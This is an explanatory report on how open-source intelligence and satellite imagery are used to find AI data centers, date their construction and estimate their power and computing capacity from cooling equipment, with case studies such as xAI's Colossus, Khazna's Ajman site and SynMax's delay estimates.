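# Open-source intelligence and satellite imagery for monitoring AI development and catastrophic-risk activity

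## Why AI development leaves traces that outsiders can see

Open-source intelligence means conclusions drawn from information anyone can lawfully obtain, free or for a fee. The CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024) gives a similar official American definition, intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that addresses a particular intelligence need. Commercially available information includes satellite images sold by private companies. Analysts have long used such information to monitor nuclear sites. More recently, researchers, journalists and data firms have applied the same methods to AI data centers, where companies train and run large AI systems.

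Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centers, counts a group of nearby buildings as one data center if they run chips specialized for AI and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 km. These sites are conspicuous because their chips turn a lot of electricity into heat in a small space, and the electricity has to be brought into the building and the heat removed from it.

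### Why the sites are so large

The computation used to train frontier models, the most capable models of their day, grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 4 model with about 500 trillion trillion operations, which would take a 2024 iPad Pro about 400,000 years. To finish in a reasonable time, developers must run very many chips in parallel, and they pack the chips close together so that data can move between them quickly. One standard Nvidia rack, or cabinet, holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). It is a little over 2 m tall, takes up about half a square meter of floor, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with the 10 kilowatts common for racks in other data centers.

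Thousands of such racks together draw power on the scale of a city. A site of one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 megawatts, MW) draws about as much as a million American homes. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, and some 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten.

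Only a few countries also have enough power for an AI build-out on the scale expected in the US, though many could host a single large site. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of average US power generation but around 90% of Britain's.

All this depends on companies continuing to concentrate their chips. They could instead spread one training run over several smaller sites to use spare power wherever they found it. In late 2025, Epoch AI guessed that training at single sites would remain normal for another two years, but called this far from certain. If that guess is wrong, outsiders will have to find more sites, and the sites will be smaller.

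### From the power line to the cooling fans

Electricity usually arrives from the grid at high voltage, and a substation lowers the voltage and distributes the power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that a site of 100 MW or more needs large transformers and switchgear and in some cases a new substation. In the United States, the substation is typically an open gray lot with steel frames, transformer boxes and cables. In China and the Gulf states, it is often inside its own building, which makes it harder to recognize.

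Some operators also generate power on site, mostly with natural gas turbines, whose exhaust stacks look like circles from above. Nearly all keep backup diesel generators, which look like long boxes in rows beside the main hall. The plans for one site that Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic list 238 of them.

AI chips use only part of the power that a data center draws, and the rest goes to other equipment or is lost. Epoch AI has calculated the chips' share from Nvidia's reference designs. For every watt the chips draw, the whole server draws 1.53 watts, because it also contains ordinary processors and networking parts. Switches and management computers outside the servers raise that total by 14%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise it by a further 40%. At full load, the facility therefore draws 2.44 watts for every watt the chips draw, which puts the chips' share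 at about 41%. Real sites will differ from the reference designs, especially in their cooling.

Nearly all of this power becomes heat. Liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to a loop of water, which carries it out of the hall. The water then commonly goes to one of two kinds of chiller. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator with its coils in a stream of outside air. From above, it looks like a box with a grid of small fans, 24 to a unit at Abilene. A water-cooled chiller, usually indoors, passes the heat to a second loop of water that runs to a cooling tower outside, where some of the water evaporates. Cooling towers have fewer, much larger fans, which measure 5.5 m across at a Google site in Omaha.

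Data centers release their heat outdoors. Fans and air conditioners can cool an ordinary data center, but dense AI racks need heavy cooling equipment with free access to outside air. The cooling units, generators, any turbines and usually the substation stand outdoors, while the chips and whatever they are computing are hidden under the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation to distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory of the same size.

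A building without a visible row of fans may still hold AI hardware. Amazon's standard building, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as racks grow denser, which is physically plausible but remains a forecast.

### Three units of size

The industry measures data centers by power more often than by floor area, but people use "power" to mean different things. A hypothetical site with 10,000 AI chips, each drawing 1,000 watts, illustrates the difference.

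IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment alone. The chips at this site draw 10 MW. Multiplying that by 1.53 for servers and 1.14 for networking gives an IT power of about 17.4 MW.

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence. The site needs 24.4 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 20.9 MW at 1.2. Ordinary PUE is based on average energy use over a period such as a year, and it tends to be lower because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Press reports seldom make clear whether a figure in megawatts refers to IT power or to the whole facility, and the two differ enough that reports about the same building can seem to describe different ones.

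A site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents is the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, that would match its peak performance. Epoch AI rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If each of the imaginary site's 10,000 chips reaches 5 × 10^15, the site has 10,000 × 5 / 1.979, or about 25,300 H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent is necessary because power alone is a poor guide to computing capacity. In late November 2026, Epoch AI credited Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, and Abilene with less power (824 MW) but more computing capacity (1,019,000 H100-equivalents). The difference comes from the chips, which outsiders cannot see.

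### What images can resolve

An image's resolution is the width of ground covered by one pixel, so 30 cm is finer than 10 m. Revisit time is the interval between chances to photograph the same place. Observers generally have to choose between finer resolution and shorter revisit times.

The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites produce free images at 10 m resolution and pass over most land about every five days. Commercial operators such as Airbus and Vantor sell images at 30 to 50 cm, either from an archive or to order. One Sentinel-2 pixel covers the same ground as 400 pixels at 50 cm, or about 1,100 at 30 cm. Each of the Omaha fans would be 18 pixels wide in a 30 cm image but only about half a pixel wide in a Sentinel-2 image, which is too small to make out.

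Sentinel-2 images show land clearing, new buildings and finished roofs at 10 m resolution, and the satellites pass often enough for an analyst to date these changes. Identifying equipment requires finer images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the main outdoor features of an AI site are recognizable at 50 cm, but the small fans on air-cooled chillers generally require better than 30 cm. Google Earth offers sharp images for free, but users cannot choose when they are taken. It therefore makes sense to follow a site in the free images and buy a sharp one when something has changed.

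All of these are optical images, which record reflected sunlight, so they fail at night and under cloud. Radar works in both conditions because the satellite sends out its own microwave pulses and records what comes back. Thermal imagery records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, so it can show whether equipment is hot, but its resolution from orbit is much coarser. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 m, which is unusually fine for a thermal sensor, yet even the big Omaha fans would be less than two pixels across. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal and radar images of data centers among the subjects for future research. Most of the thermal evidence so far comes from drones and aircraft, which fly much closer.

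### Who watches, and why

The best-known public effort began on 4 November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented a free database of 13 large sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI estimated that these sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. It built the database because, as its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, insiders have plenty of proprietary data and many other people have none. By the end of November 2026, the database had grown to 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. In early December, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

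SemiAnalysis sells a much larger map, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, which covers more than 5,000 facilities. The firm tracks them through property records, permits, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images analyzed partly with computer vision. Cloud companies buy the model to watch one another, chip and equipment makers use it to see where their products will be needed, and investors use it to judge whether promised capacity is arriving. Outsiders cannot audit the model, and the description of its coverage comes from SemiAnalysis itself.

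The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy organization that also analyzes satellite images of nuclear sites, instead wants to know whether analysts can use images to verify companies' announcements and compliance with agreements that states may one day make. Its report endorses much of Epoch AI's approach, but the author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the report is not fully independent confirmation.

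Some firms also track construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* uses monthly satellite checks of data center campuses across the United States, with start dates for more than 1,300 buildings. The firm does this because, it says, companies announce far more than they build and permits record only plans. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports the same gap, citing an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to 11 GW of capacity promised for 2026 showed no sign of construction that February.

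Journalists often use such data. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the *Financial Times* used images and analysis from SynMax, another tracking firm, to argue that large projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others would run more than three months late. The companies denied this. SynMax sells this kind of analysis and the companies have an interest in appearing on schedule, so there is good reason to look at the images themselves.

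Reporters sometimes also collect their own evidence, usually where neighbors have complained. Residents near the gas plant that powers xAI's data centers around Memphis told CBS News that the noise gave them migraines and sleepless nights. For *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a thermal camera over the plant in early 2026 and recorded more than a dozen turbines running without permits. State regulators maintained that turbines on trailers didn't need permits, a legal dispute that didn't depend on what the computers were doing.

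Governments also use open sources, alongside national technical means, which are the satellites and other methods a state uses to monitor another without its cooperation. Their reasons range from planning the electricity grid to tracking foreign rivals.

### Four questions, with less certainty at each step

These observers ask different questions about the same buildings: whether a site exists, how large it is, whether it is running, and what its operator uses it for. Answers based on outside evidence become less certain roughly in that order.

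A site's existence is the easiest thing to establish, provided that analysts know where to look. A gigawatt site is hard to mistake in satellite imagery, but the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can always find one without a tip, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI usually starts from news, company announcements or other databases. It concedes that sites below 100 MW are easy to miss and could add up to a significant share of the total.

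Estimates of size are less precise. Analysts count the cooling units and calculate how much power those units could serve. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 MW would usually mean a true value between 71 and 140 MW. Estimates of computing capacity are even less certain because they normally also require a guess about the chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI and computing power, argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to determine the number and type of chips, or the power they consume, from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists agrees about the chips and defends only broad estimates of capacity, so the two positions differ less than they first seem to.

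Thermal images can help show whether a data center is running, which rooftop equipment alone does not establish. At a data center in Vineland with a reported start date of October 2025, a SynMax drone survey found the cooling units of a 50 MW building in place but uniformly cold, and the firm concluded that the building had no power yet. Warm units would have shown that the building was running, but not how much power it was using. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity, and a single warm image cannot show where in that range a site falls.

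Outside evidence is weakest on who uses a data center and for what. AI companies rent much of their capacity from cloud providers under contracts that are often secret. Even for a site that Google owns and fills with its own chips, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives figures for power and computing but labels its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". SemiAnalysis offers its customers a building-by-building breakdown of OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts into training and inference (running finished models for users). Its public description does not explain how it produces that breakdown, and a building's roof looks the same in a photograph whether the chips inside are used for training or inference.

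## Optical satellite images: finding sites and dating construction

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

To check whether a sharp satellite image shows an AI data center, an analyst starts with the largest building. The main hall usually has a flat or gently sloping roof, which makes it easy to mount cooling equipment, and the roof is often white or pale to reflect sunlight. A large warehouse can look much the same, so the analyst next checks the ground along the walls. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a building with only trucks and loading areas beside it is probably a warehouse. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation point to a data center.

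Some of this equipment is easy to confuse. Air-cooled chillers and backup generators both look like rows of boxes, but only the chillers have fans on top. Gas turbines are bigger than backup generators. A substation contains transformers, which look like large blocks, but a switchyard generally has none because it reroutes power without changing its voltage. Even experienced analysts can misidentify equipment: Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, so its power estimate for the building was far too high.

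xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, has almost every one of these features, and the Federation of American Scientists labels them in an image from 19 October 2025. A large building with a flat white roof stands in the middle. Its analyst concedes that the hall might not be recognizable on its own, and identifies it by its size and by what surrounds it. There are three substations, whose thin steel frames can throw visible shadows. Twelve gas turbines, the subject of a permit dispute, stand in rows facing the same way, and the backup generators are pale boxes like shipping containers. Colossus is unusual in having both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. West of the hall is a parking lot, and just south of that an unpaved lot with what are probably mobile containers, which suggests that building work was continuing at a site already in operation.

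In July 2024, the local utility had marked two of the three substations on a Google Earth image, one with a capacity of 8 MW and the other, still planned at the time, with 150 MW. The third is about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the Federation's analyst inferred a similar capacity. This agrees with the utility's plans, but the utility had announced them months before the satellite took the picture, so it was hardly a blind test. An analyst who only counted substations would have given far too much weight to the 8 MW one, which was there before xAI needed it and supplies only a small part of the site's power. Equipment next to a data center may also have nothing to do with it.

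These signs come mostly from large American sites, and the Federation of American Scientists treats them as guidelines for facilities of at least 50 to 100 MW. A smaller data center may occupy part of an existing office or industrial building and show none of them.

### The order of construction

Most of the equipment that identifies a site as a data center arrives late in construction. The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning, when engineers test the systems and bring them into service.

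Free Sentinel-2 images, which have 10 m pixels, are best for dating clearing and roofing, because both change the color of a large area. A hall 300 m long and 100 m wide covers about 300 pixels. Analysts can also see roughly when a new building begins, although bare earth and a fresh foundation may be hard to tell apart. Dating the steel frame requires sharper images, because a beam is far narrower than a pixel. Cladding is hard to date from directly overhead because the walls are barely visible. Cooling units also require sharp images to date, and commissioning may change nothing on the outside of the building.

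Satellite images can only date construction to an interval. If one image shows bare ground and the next shows a roof, the roof went on between the two. In clear weather, Sentinel-2 can narrow this interval to about five days. High-resolution images are much more sporadic, and Epoch AI says that their frequency and the low resolution of free images limit how precisely it can date construction.

Cloud widens the interval. Sentinel-2 passes over a site about six times in 30 days. If cloud hid the site on half of all passes, each independent of the others, an analyst would go a whole month without a clear view only once in 64 months. At 80% cloud it would happen about one month in four. Real cloud comes in spells, so long gaps are more common than this arithmetic suggests. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a training webinar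 from an American nonprofit, introduces a free script that can blend images from several passes to reduce the effect of cloud. The blended picture no longer belongs to a single day, which is a drawback for anyone trying to date a change. (The webinar calls these 10 m images "high resolution", a term that the Federation of American Scientists keeps for anything better than 1 m.)

Sharp images taken late in construction are most informative when they show that something is missing. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives an example from SemiAnalysis's own tracking. The data center operator Core Scientific had promised its customer CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025, some of it at a campus in Denton, Texas. An image from 29 October showed several buildings there with no chillers, and SemiAnalysis concluded that Core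 Scientific would miss the deadline. This inference is strong because a dense AI hall that depends on outdoor chillers cannot run without them.

Chillers on the roof are much weaker evidence that a building is operating. At the 50 MW building in Vineland, New Jersey, that SynMax surveyed by drone, Knuhtsen and colleagues counted the first 25 MW as delivered in about October 2025 because its chillers were on the roof. They estimated that roughly 25 MW was operating by mid-December, while the second batch of chillers was still being installed. Yet cooling units already covered the whole roof when SynMax found the building cold. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the thermal evidence is more direct evidence of whether the building had power.

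Parking lots are even weaker evidence. SynMax's *The Unseen Progress* describes two buildings at Google's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, as probably finished but not fully powered, because their parking lots were incomplete or not fully occupied. The Federation of American Scientists warns that vehicles show only that staff are probably on site. An automated building needs few people, and the cars in a busy lot may belong to construction workers.

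A halt in construction is visible as a lack of change between images. Epoch AI noticed one at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where work on the second phase paused in January 2025, and took it as a sign that the phase would need longer than planned. The images could not show why Microsoft had stopped. SynMax has announced a weekly score for construction progress, with 0 for none observed, 1 for limited and 2 for significant. Several zeros in a row would suggest that a site had stalled, provided that the analyst had a usable image each week, but indoor work would also score zero.

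Builders sometimes install AI chips before finishing the permanent building. In 2025, Meta put clusters of chips into large climate-controlled tents while the building's concrete walls were still curing. According to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), crews cleared the land by 27 April 2025 and put up the first structures by 22 June, and the project came online faster than any other in the firm's 2025 data. An analyst who took a finished roof as the sign that computing had started would have dated it too late.

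Satellites can also photograph a building's interior before the roof goes on. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders intend to install, and an analyst could use this number to estimate capacity. Archived images are therefore useful even for a site that nobody identified until it was finished.

### Khazna's dates at Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists used this sequence to check announcements by the Emirati company Khazna Data Centers about a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground on the site, which would have 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. The announcement was accurate. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line through disturbed soil, and a sharper Google Earth image from 16 November shows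 that the line was the start of a paved road.

Khazna next reported, on 21 April 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete, but later satellite images show that they were not. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground to the east. The Federation's analyst considers it impossible that the steel was up by 21 April. Eighteen days is a short time to finish such a frame, but the 3 April image alone cannot rule it out. On 28 May and 10 June, pale material, probably concrete slabs, was still spreading over a dark foundation layer. The metal framework was nearing completion only on 22 August, four months after the claim, and even then the eastern end was still exposed foundation.

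All this assumes that by "steel structures" Khazna meant the metal framework visible from above. The Federation's analyst allows that the company may have meant something else, perhaps parts not yet on the site. A contractor could have finished making the steel but not yet put it up. The images therefore refute the most natural reading of the press release, but they don't show that anyone meant to mislead.

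The completion date also moved. In October 2024, Khazna expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 for the "initial project phase". The delay is about 15 months if both dates refer to the same milestone, which is not certain. The new date was more credible because it allowed 26 months from the announcement, and data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. A free image from 13 November 2025, six weeks after the original deadline, shows significant progress on the roof, but cooling and commissioning normally come later.

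The Federation's analyst suspects that the steel announcement was either optimistic or timed to make the project look further along than it was. The second explanation seems somewhat less likely, because Khazna pushed back its completion date in the same month, which a company trying to hide a delay would be unlikely to do.

### Finding a site in the first place

Analysts knew where Ajman was, but Epoch AI discovered Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, which at first seems to contradict the Federation of American Scientists' view that optical images are poorly suited to finding unknown sites.

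Epoch AI learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, and had read that some were in Madison County. Its researchers looked over a large part of the county in Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they saw buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched those at an Amazon data center the researchers had already identified in Indiana.

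The researchers therefore already knew the owner, the county and what the building should look like. Knowing the design was especially useful with Amazon, whose standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans. If the same halls had belonged to an unknown company with its own design, the researchers could still have spotted the cleared land, but they couldn't have confirmed the find by matching the buildings to a known design. The case shows that images can turn a rough location into an exact one, which is consistent with the Federation's view.

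Another of Epoch AI's finds comes closer to discovery without a tip. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites that nobody had pointed them to. But they were searching a small area that they already knew had attracted one data center, and data centers tend to cluster where there is power.

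The Center for Progressive Reform teaches ways to narrow the search with documents. For a planned Amazon site in Richmond County, North Carolina, its trainer found a bare outline of the project in a trade magazine and traced it onto a map to compare it with power lines and land cover. A drawing of another proposed data center in the state showed a highway, a property line, a stream and a scale bar. The trainer could start from the address and stretch the drawing over a map until these features lined up. An analyst can do this before anyone has cleared the land, and then check the free images until work starts.

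Searching a whole country is harder because the stage of construction that is easiest to see looks similar for many kinds of project. At Ajman, an image from 3 May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, shows two fenced construction yards with some white storage units. These could have been the start of many kinds of project, and there was a housing development nearby. The chillers and generators that would identify the site are installed near the end of construction, and seeing them requires sharp images, which cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging a 100 km by 100 km area once would cost about $150,000. A cheaper approach is to flag every large clearing in the free images, wait, and buy sharp images of the few where large halls appear, but this would tend to find a site months after work began.

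### Automated detection

An analyst could in principle automate part of this search by training a model on images of known data centers and of similar buildings, running it on images of a region, and examining whatever it flags. The Federation of American Scientists says that this requires many training images and that data centers are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings. It calls practical use of the method "primarily conceptual at present".

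SemiAnalysis already has something similar. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention a "Vision Model" trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, which they use to check how much data center capacity is under construction in the United States. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because SemiAnalysis has a list of thousands of facilities, and assessing progress at known sites is much easier than scanning a country for unknown ones.

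A detector's usefulness for the harder task depends on the share of data centers it misses and the share of other buildings it wrongly flags. Even a low rate of wrong flags matters, because data centers are rare. A hypothetical country might have 500,000 large buildings, of which 500 are data centers. A detector that finds 95% of the data centers and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would produce 475 correct detections and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged buildings would be a data center. A team of analysts could still check the roughly 5,500 flagged buildings by eye, rather than all 500,000. But the detector would miss 25 data centers, and if those had an unusual design or were disguised, further passes with the same detector would probably miss them again. A general claim that software can find data centers therefore means little without both rates, measured on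 buildings that were not in the training data.

### Why area is not capacity

Once analysts have found a site, its area is the easiest thing to measure, but it can be a misleading guide to how much computing the site holds. Meta's Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is an example. For *من حقول زراعية إلى مدينة حوسبة* (roughly, "From farm fields to a computing city"), Al Jazeera's open-source unit compared Planet Labs images taken between December 2024 and July 2026 and measured the visible works at about 12.6 square kilometers, or some 136 million square feet.

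Meta plans about 10 million square feet of buildings there, roughly 7% of that area. The rest consists of roads, service yards, water basins and ground that crews were still leveling. Al Jazeera points out that the two figures are consistent, because one describes floor space and the other describes land. Mistaking the whole area for buildings would overstate the size of the data center more than thirteenfold.

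In July 2026, Meta announced that it would expand the site to 5 GW, which it describes as capacity for computing equipment. That would be about 400 MW of IT power per square kilometer of works. The developer of the OpenAI site in Shackelford County, Texas, plans 1.4 GW of IT power on 4.9 square kilometers, or about 290 MW per square kilometer. Khazna plans 100 MW in Ajman on a footprint of 100,000 square meters, or 1,000 MW per square kilometer. At that ratio, the land in Louisiana would hold 12.6 GW, two and a half times what Meta has announced. The ratios differ partly because one company reports a compact footprint while another site includes miles of roads and yards, a difference that an analyst with only an outline cannot correct for.

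The 5 GW figure is also a plan. The July images show some buildings at an advanced stage and wide areas still being prepared. The cleared area was already close to its eventual size, since Meta is reported to hold about 14.8 square kilometers there, but most of the capacity had not been built. Land area is therefore better evidence of what a company intends to build than of what it can run today.

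### SynMax's estimate of delays

The most prominent use of construction dates so far has been the SynMax estimate behind a *Financial Times* report on late data centers. The report, published on 16 April 2026, said almost 40% of US projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. SynMax's own account, *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*, gives the figure as about 40% of "2026 energy projects". That may just be a loose label, but SynMax also tracks power plants, so it is not entirely clear what the percentage covers.

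SynMax says that its analysis relies only on observation, not permits or interviews. It records when a developer clears the land and when the first structure goes up, then uses past projects to estimate when the new one will come online. Its review of 138 projects due in 2025, with a combined capacity of 9 GW, found that the typical build had become five months shorter than in older models. This makes it less likely that SynMax calls projects late because it assumes builders are slow.

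In three of SynMax's published examples, the median forecast date is exactly 413 days after the building's first structures appeared. One building, promised for 30 June 2026, had its first structures on 3 March 2026 and has a median forecast of 20 April 2027. Another, promised for the same day, had its first structures on 13 November 2025 and has a median forecast of 31 December 2026. A third, due at the end of 2027, had its first structures on 24 March 2026 and has a median forecast of 11 May 2027, well ahead of schedule. At least in these examples, the forecast appears to be one observed date plus a fixed historical interval. This method is sensible for a large group of projects, but for a single building it doesn't account for whether the developer has hired a second shift or is still waiting for a transformer.

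Whether a project counts as late also depends on the deadline used, since it can miss its original date and still meet a revised one. SynMax complains that companies announce dates years in advance and then quietly change them, so it now tracks both the original and current targets. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (June 2026) measures delay against the date in a company's earnings guidance or in the records of SynMax's partner IIR Energy. By that standard, several projects were ahead of schedule in the near term, while companies had postponed about 4.5 GW until late 2027.

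OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy rejected the report. OpenAI said its program was on schedule, and Oracle said every data center it was building for OpenAI was "moving forward on time". SB Energy, the developer of OpenAI's site in Milam County, Texas, said the work there was on pace to be among the fastest ever.

The images of the Texas sites do not settle the dispute, because the two sides may be talking about different deadlines. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the entire ten-building campus in Shackelford County. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the developer had promised only the first building for late 2026, and Epoch AI expected the full campus at the end of 2028. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, only one of them with signs of development, which would put the project far behind the schedule Tom's Hardware gives. An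 image from 14 April shows the roof going on the first building. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but that 2027 was more realistic. Delivery here means handing a finished building to the tenant, who then has to bring it into full operation, so Oracle could meet its delivery date and SynMax could still be right that the building would not be running until 2027.

Similar estimates need the same care. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) gives a range that includes SynMax's figure, but it covers all planned data centers, not just those due in one year. Axios, citing Sightline Climate, reported that as many as half of the world's projects due in 2026 could face delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing product, dispute a related claim about American capacity that is also based on Sightline's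 data. They argue, soundly, that Sightline mostly counts large public announcements, many from newcomers with neither financing nor equipment, and so measures the projects most likely to slip. For example, they found no physical progress in satellite images of Data City, a 5 GW campus that was to open its first 300 MW in 2026. Their own forecast for the capacity that the biggest cloud companies would build themselves by the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1% in six months.

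The share of projects that count as late depends heavily on which projects a tracker includes. According to SynMax, nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 GW, were at one time announced to come online in 2026. By April, SynMax thought about 200 of them, totaling around 10 GW, were likely to do so. A tracker that included every announced project would therefore count about two-thirds of them as late.

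## Estimating power and computing capacity from cooling equipment

The cooling equipment outside a data center is a much better guide to its capacity than the land around it. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so an operator who installs too little cooling cannot run all the chips at full power. Operators also have some reason not to install far too much, because the equipment is expensive. Epoch AI uses this link to estimate the power of a site and then its computing capacity, in five calculations:

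- Cooling capacity = capacity per cooling unit × number of units
- IT power = cooling capacity / cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE
- Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)
- H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10^15)

An error in the cooling capacity carries through to everything below it.

### From fans to megawatts

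Counting the units is fairly easy once an analyst has a sharp image and knows the type of equipment. Estimating each unit's capacity is harder, because no image shows it. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity correlates closely with features visible from above: the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. For air-cooled chillers, it fitted a regression (a formula for the average relationship) that predicts capacity from the number of fans, and it uses a different formula for cooling towers.

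One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document lists their nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units (BTU) of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts. The permit's figure is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tower tons, or about 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

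This convention assumes that the water leaves the tower about 5.6 °C cooler than it entered. If the actual drop were half as large, the same flow would carry away half as much heat. The permit is good evidence of the towers' rated size, but it doesn't show how much heat they remove on a given day.

To get from cooling capacity to IT power, the analyst divides by the cooling overhead. The equipment has to remove heat from power supplies and lights as well as from computers, so cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that the cooling system typically uses 60 to 80% of the electricity that does not go to IT equipment. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the other non-IT equipment would then use 0.08 to 0.16 watts for each watt of IT power. If all of that ends up as heat inside the building, the cooling overhead is roughly 1.1.

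Dividing the Omaha building's 210.5 MW by 1.1 gives about 191 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI lists each building there at only 79 MW. Part of the gap could come from the tower ton, which is a quarter larger than an ordinary ton of cooling (12,000 BTU per hour) because a tower that serves chillers also has to remove the heat of their compressors. If Google's towers serve chillers, the estimate falls to about 153 MW, still nearly twice the listed figure. Google may also have installed spare towers or sized them for the hottest days, but the site's entry gives no reason for the difference. The close match with the permit therefore supports estimating cooling capacity from the fans, but not estimating IT power from that capacity.

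The conversion to facility power adds a smaller error. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.4, the average of 1.44 from the Uptime Institute, an industry body, and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis. The Uptime Institute figure is an average over time, and peak values should be slightly higher, so 1.4 may be a little low. PUE also depends on what operators count as IT equipment. They generally include server fans, as SemiAnalysis explains, so switching to liquid cooling can raise a site's PUE even though its total consumption falls. Still, using 1.4 instead of 1.2 raises the facility power estimate by only 17%.

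### From megawatts to chips

Suppose the cooling equipment at a site implies 100 MW of IT power, and the site uses Nvidia B200 chips in GB200 NVL72 servers. Nvidia rates each of these chips at up to 1,200 watts. With a server overhead of 1.53 and an IT overhead of 1.14, each chip accounts for about 2,093 watts of IT power, so the site can power about 47,800 of them. Each chip can perform 5 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about 2.53 times as many as an H100, so the site's computing capacity is about 121,000 H100-equivalents. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the site needs 140 MW in total.

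A disclosure by SpaceX, xAI's parent company, can be used to check this conversion. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. In it, SpaceX states that the first cluster at Colossus 2, xAI's second site in Memphis, had approximately 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers alone. Adding 14% for other IT equipment gives 239 MW, or 2,173 watts per chip. At that rate, 100 MW would supply about 46,000 chips, 4% fewer than the data sheet implies.

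The result is much less reliable when the analyst has to guess the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts 100,000 H100s at 139 MW of IT power. If the hypothetical site used H100s, its 100 MW would supply only about 72,000 of them, and the site would have 40% less computing capacity than with B200s. An analyst could not tell from the cooling equipment which of the two chips the site used.

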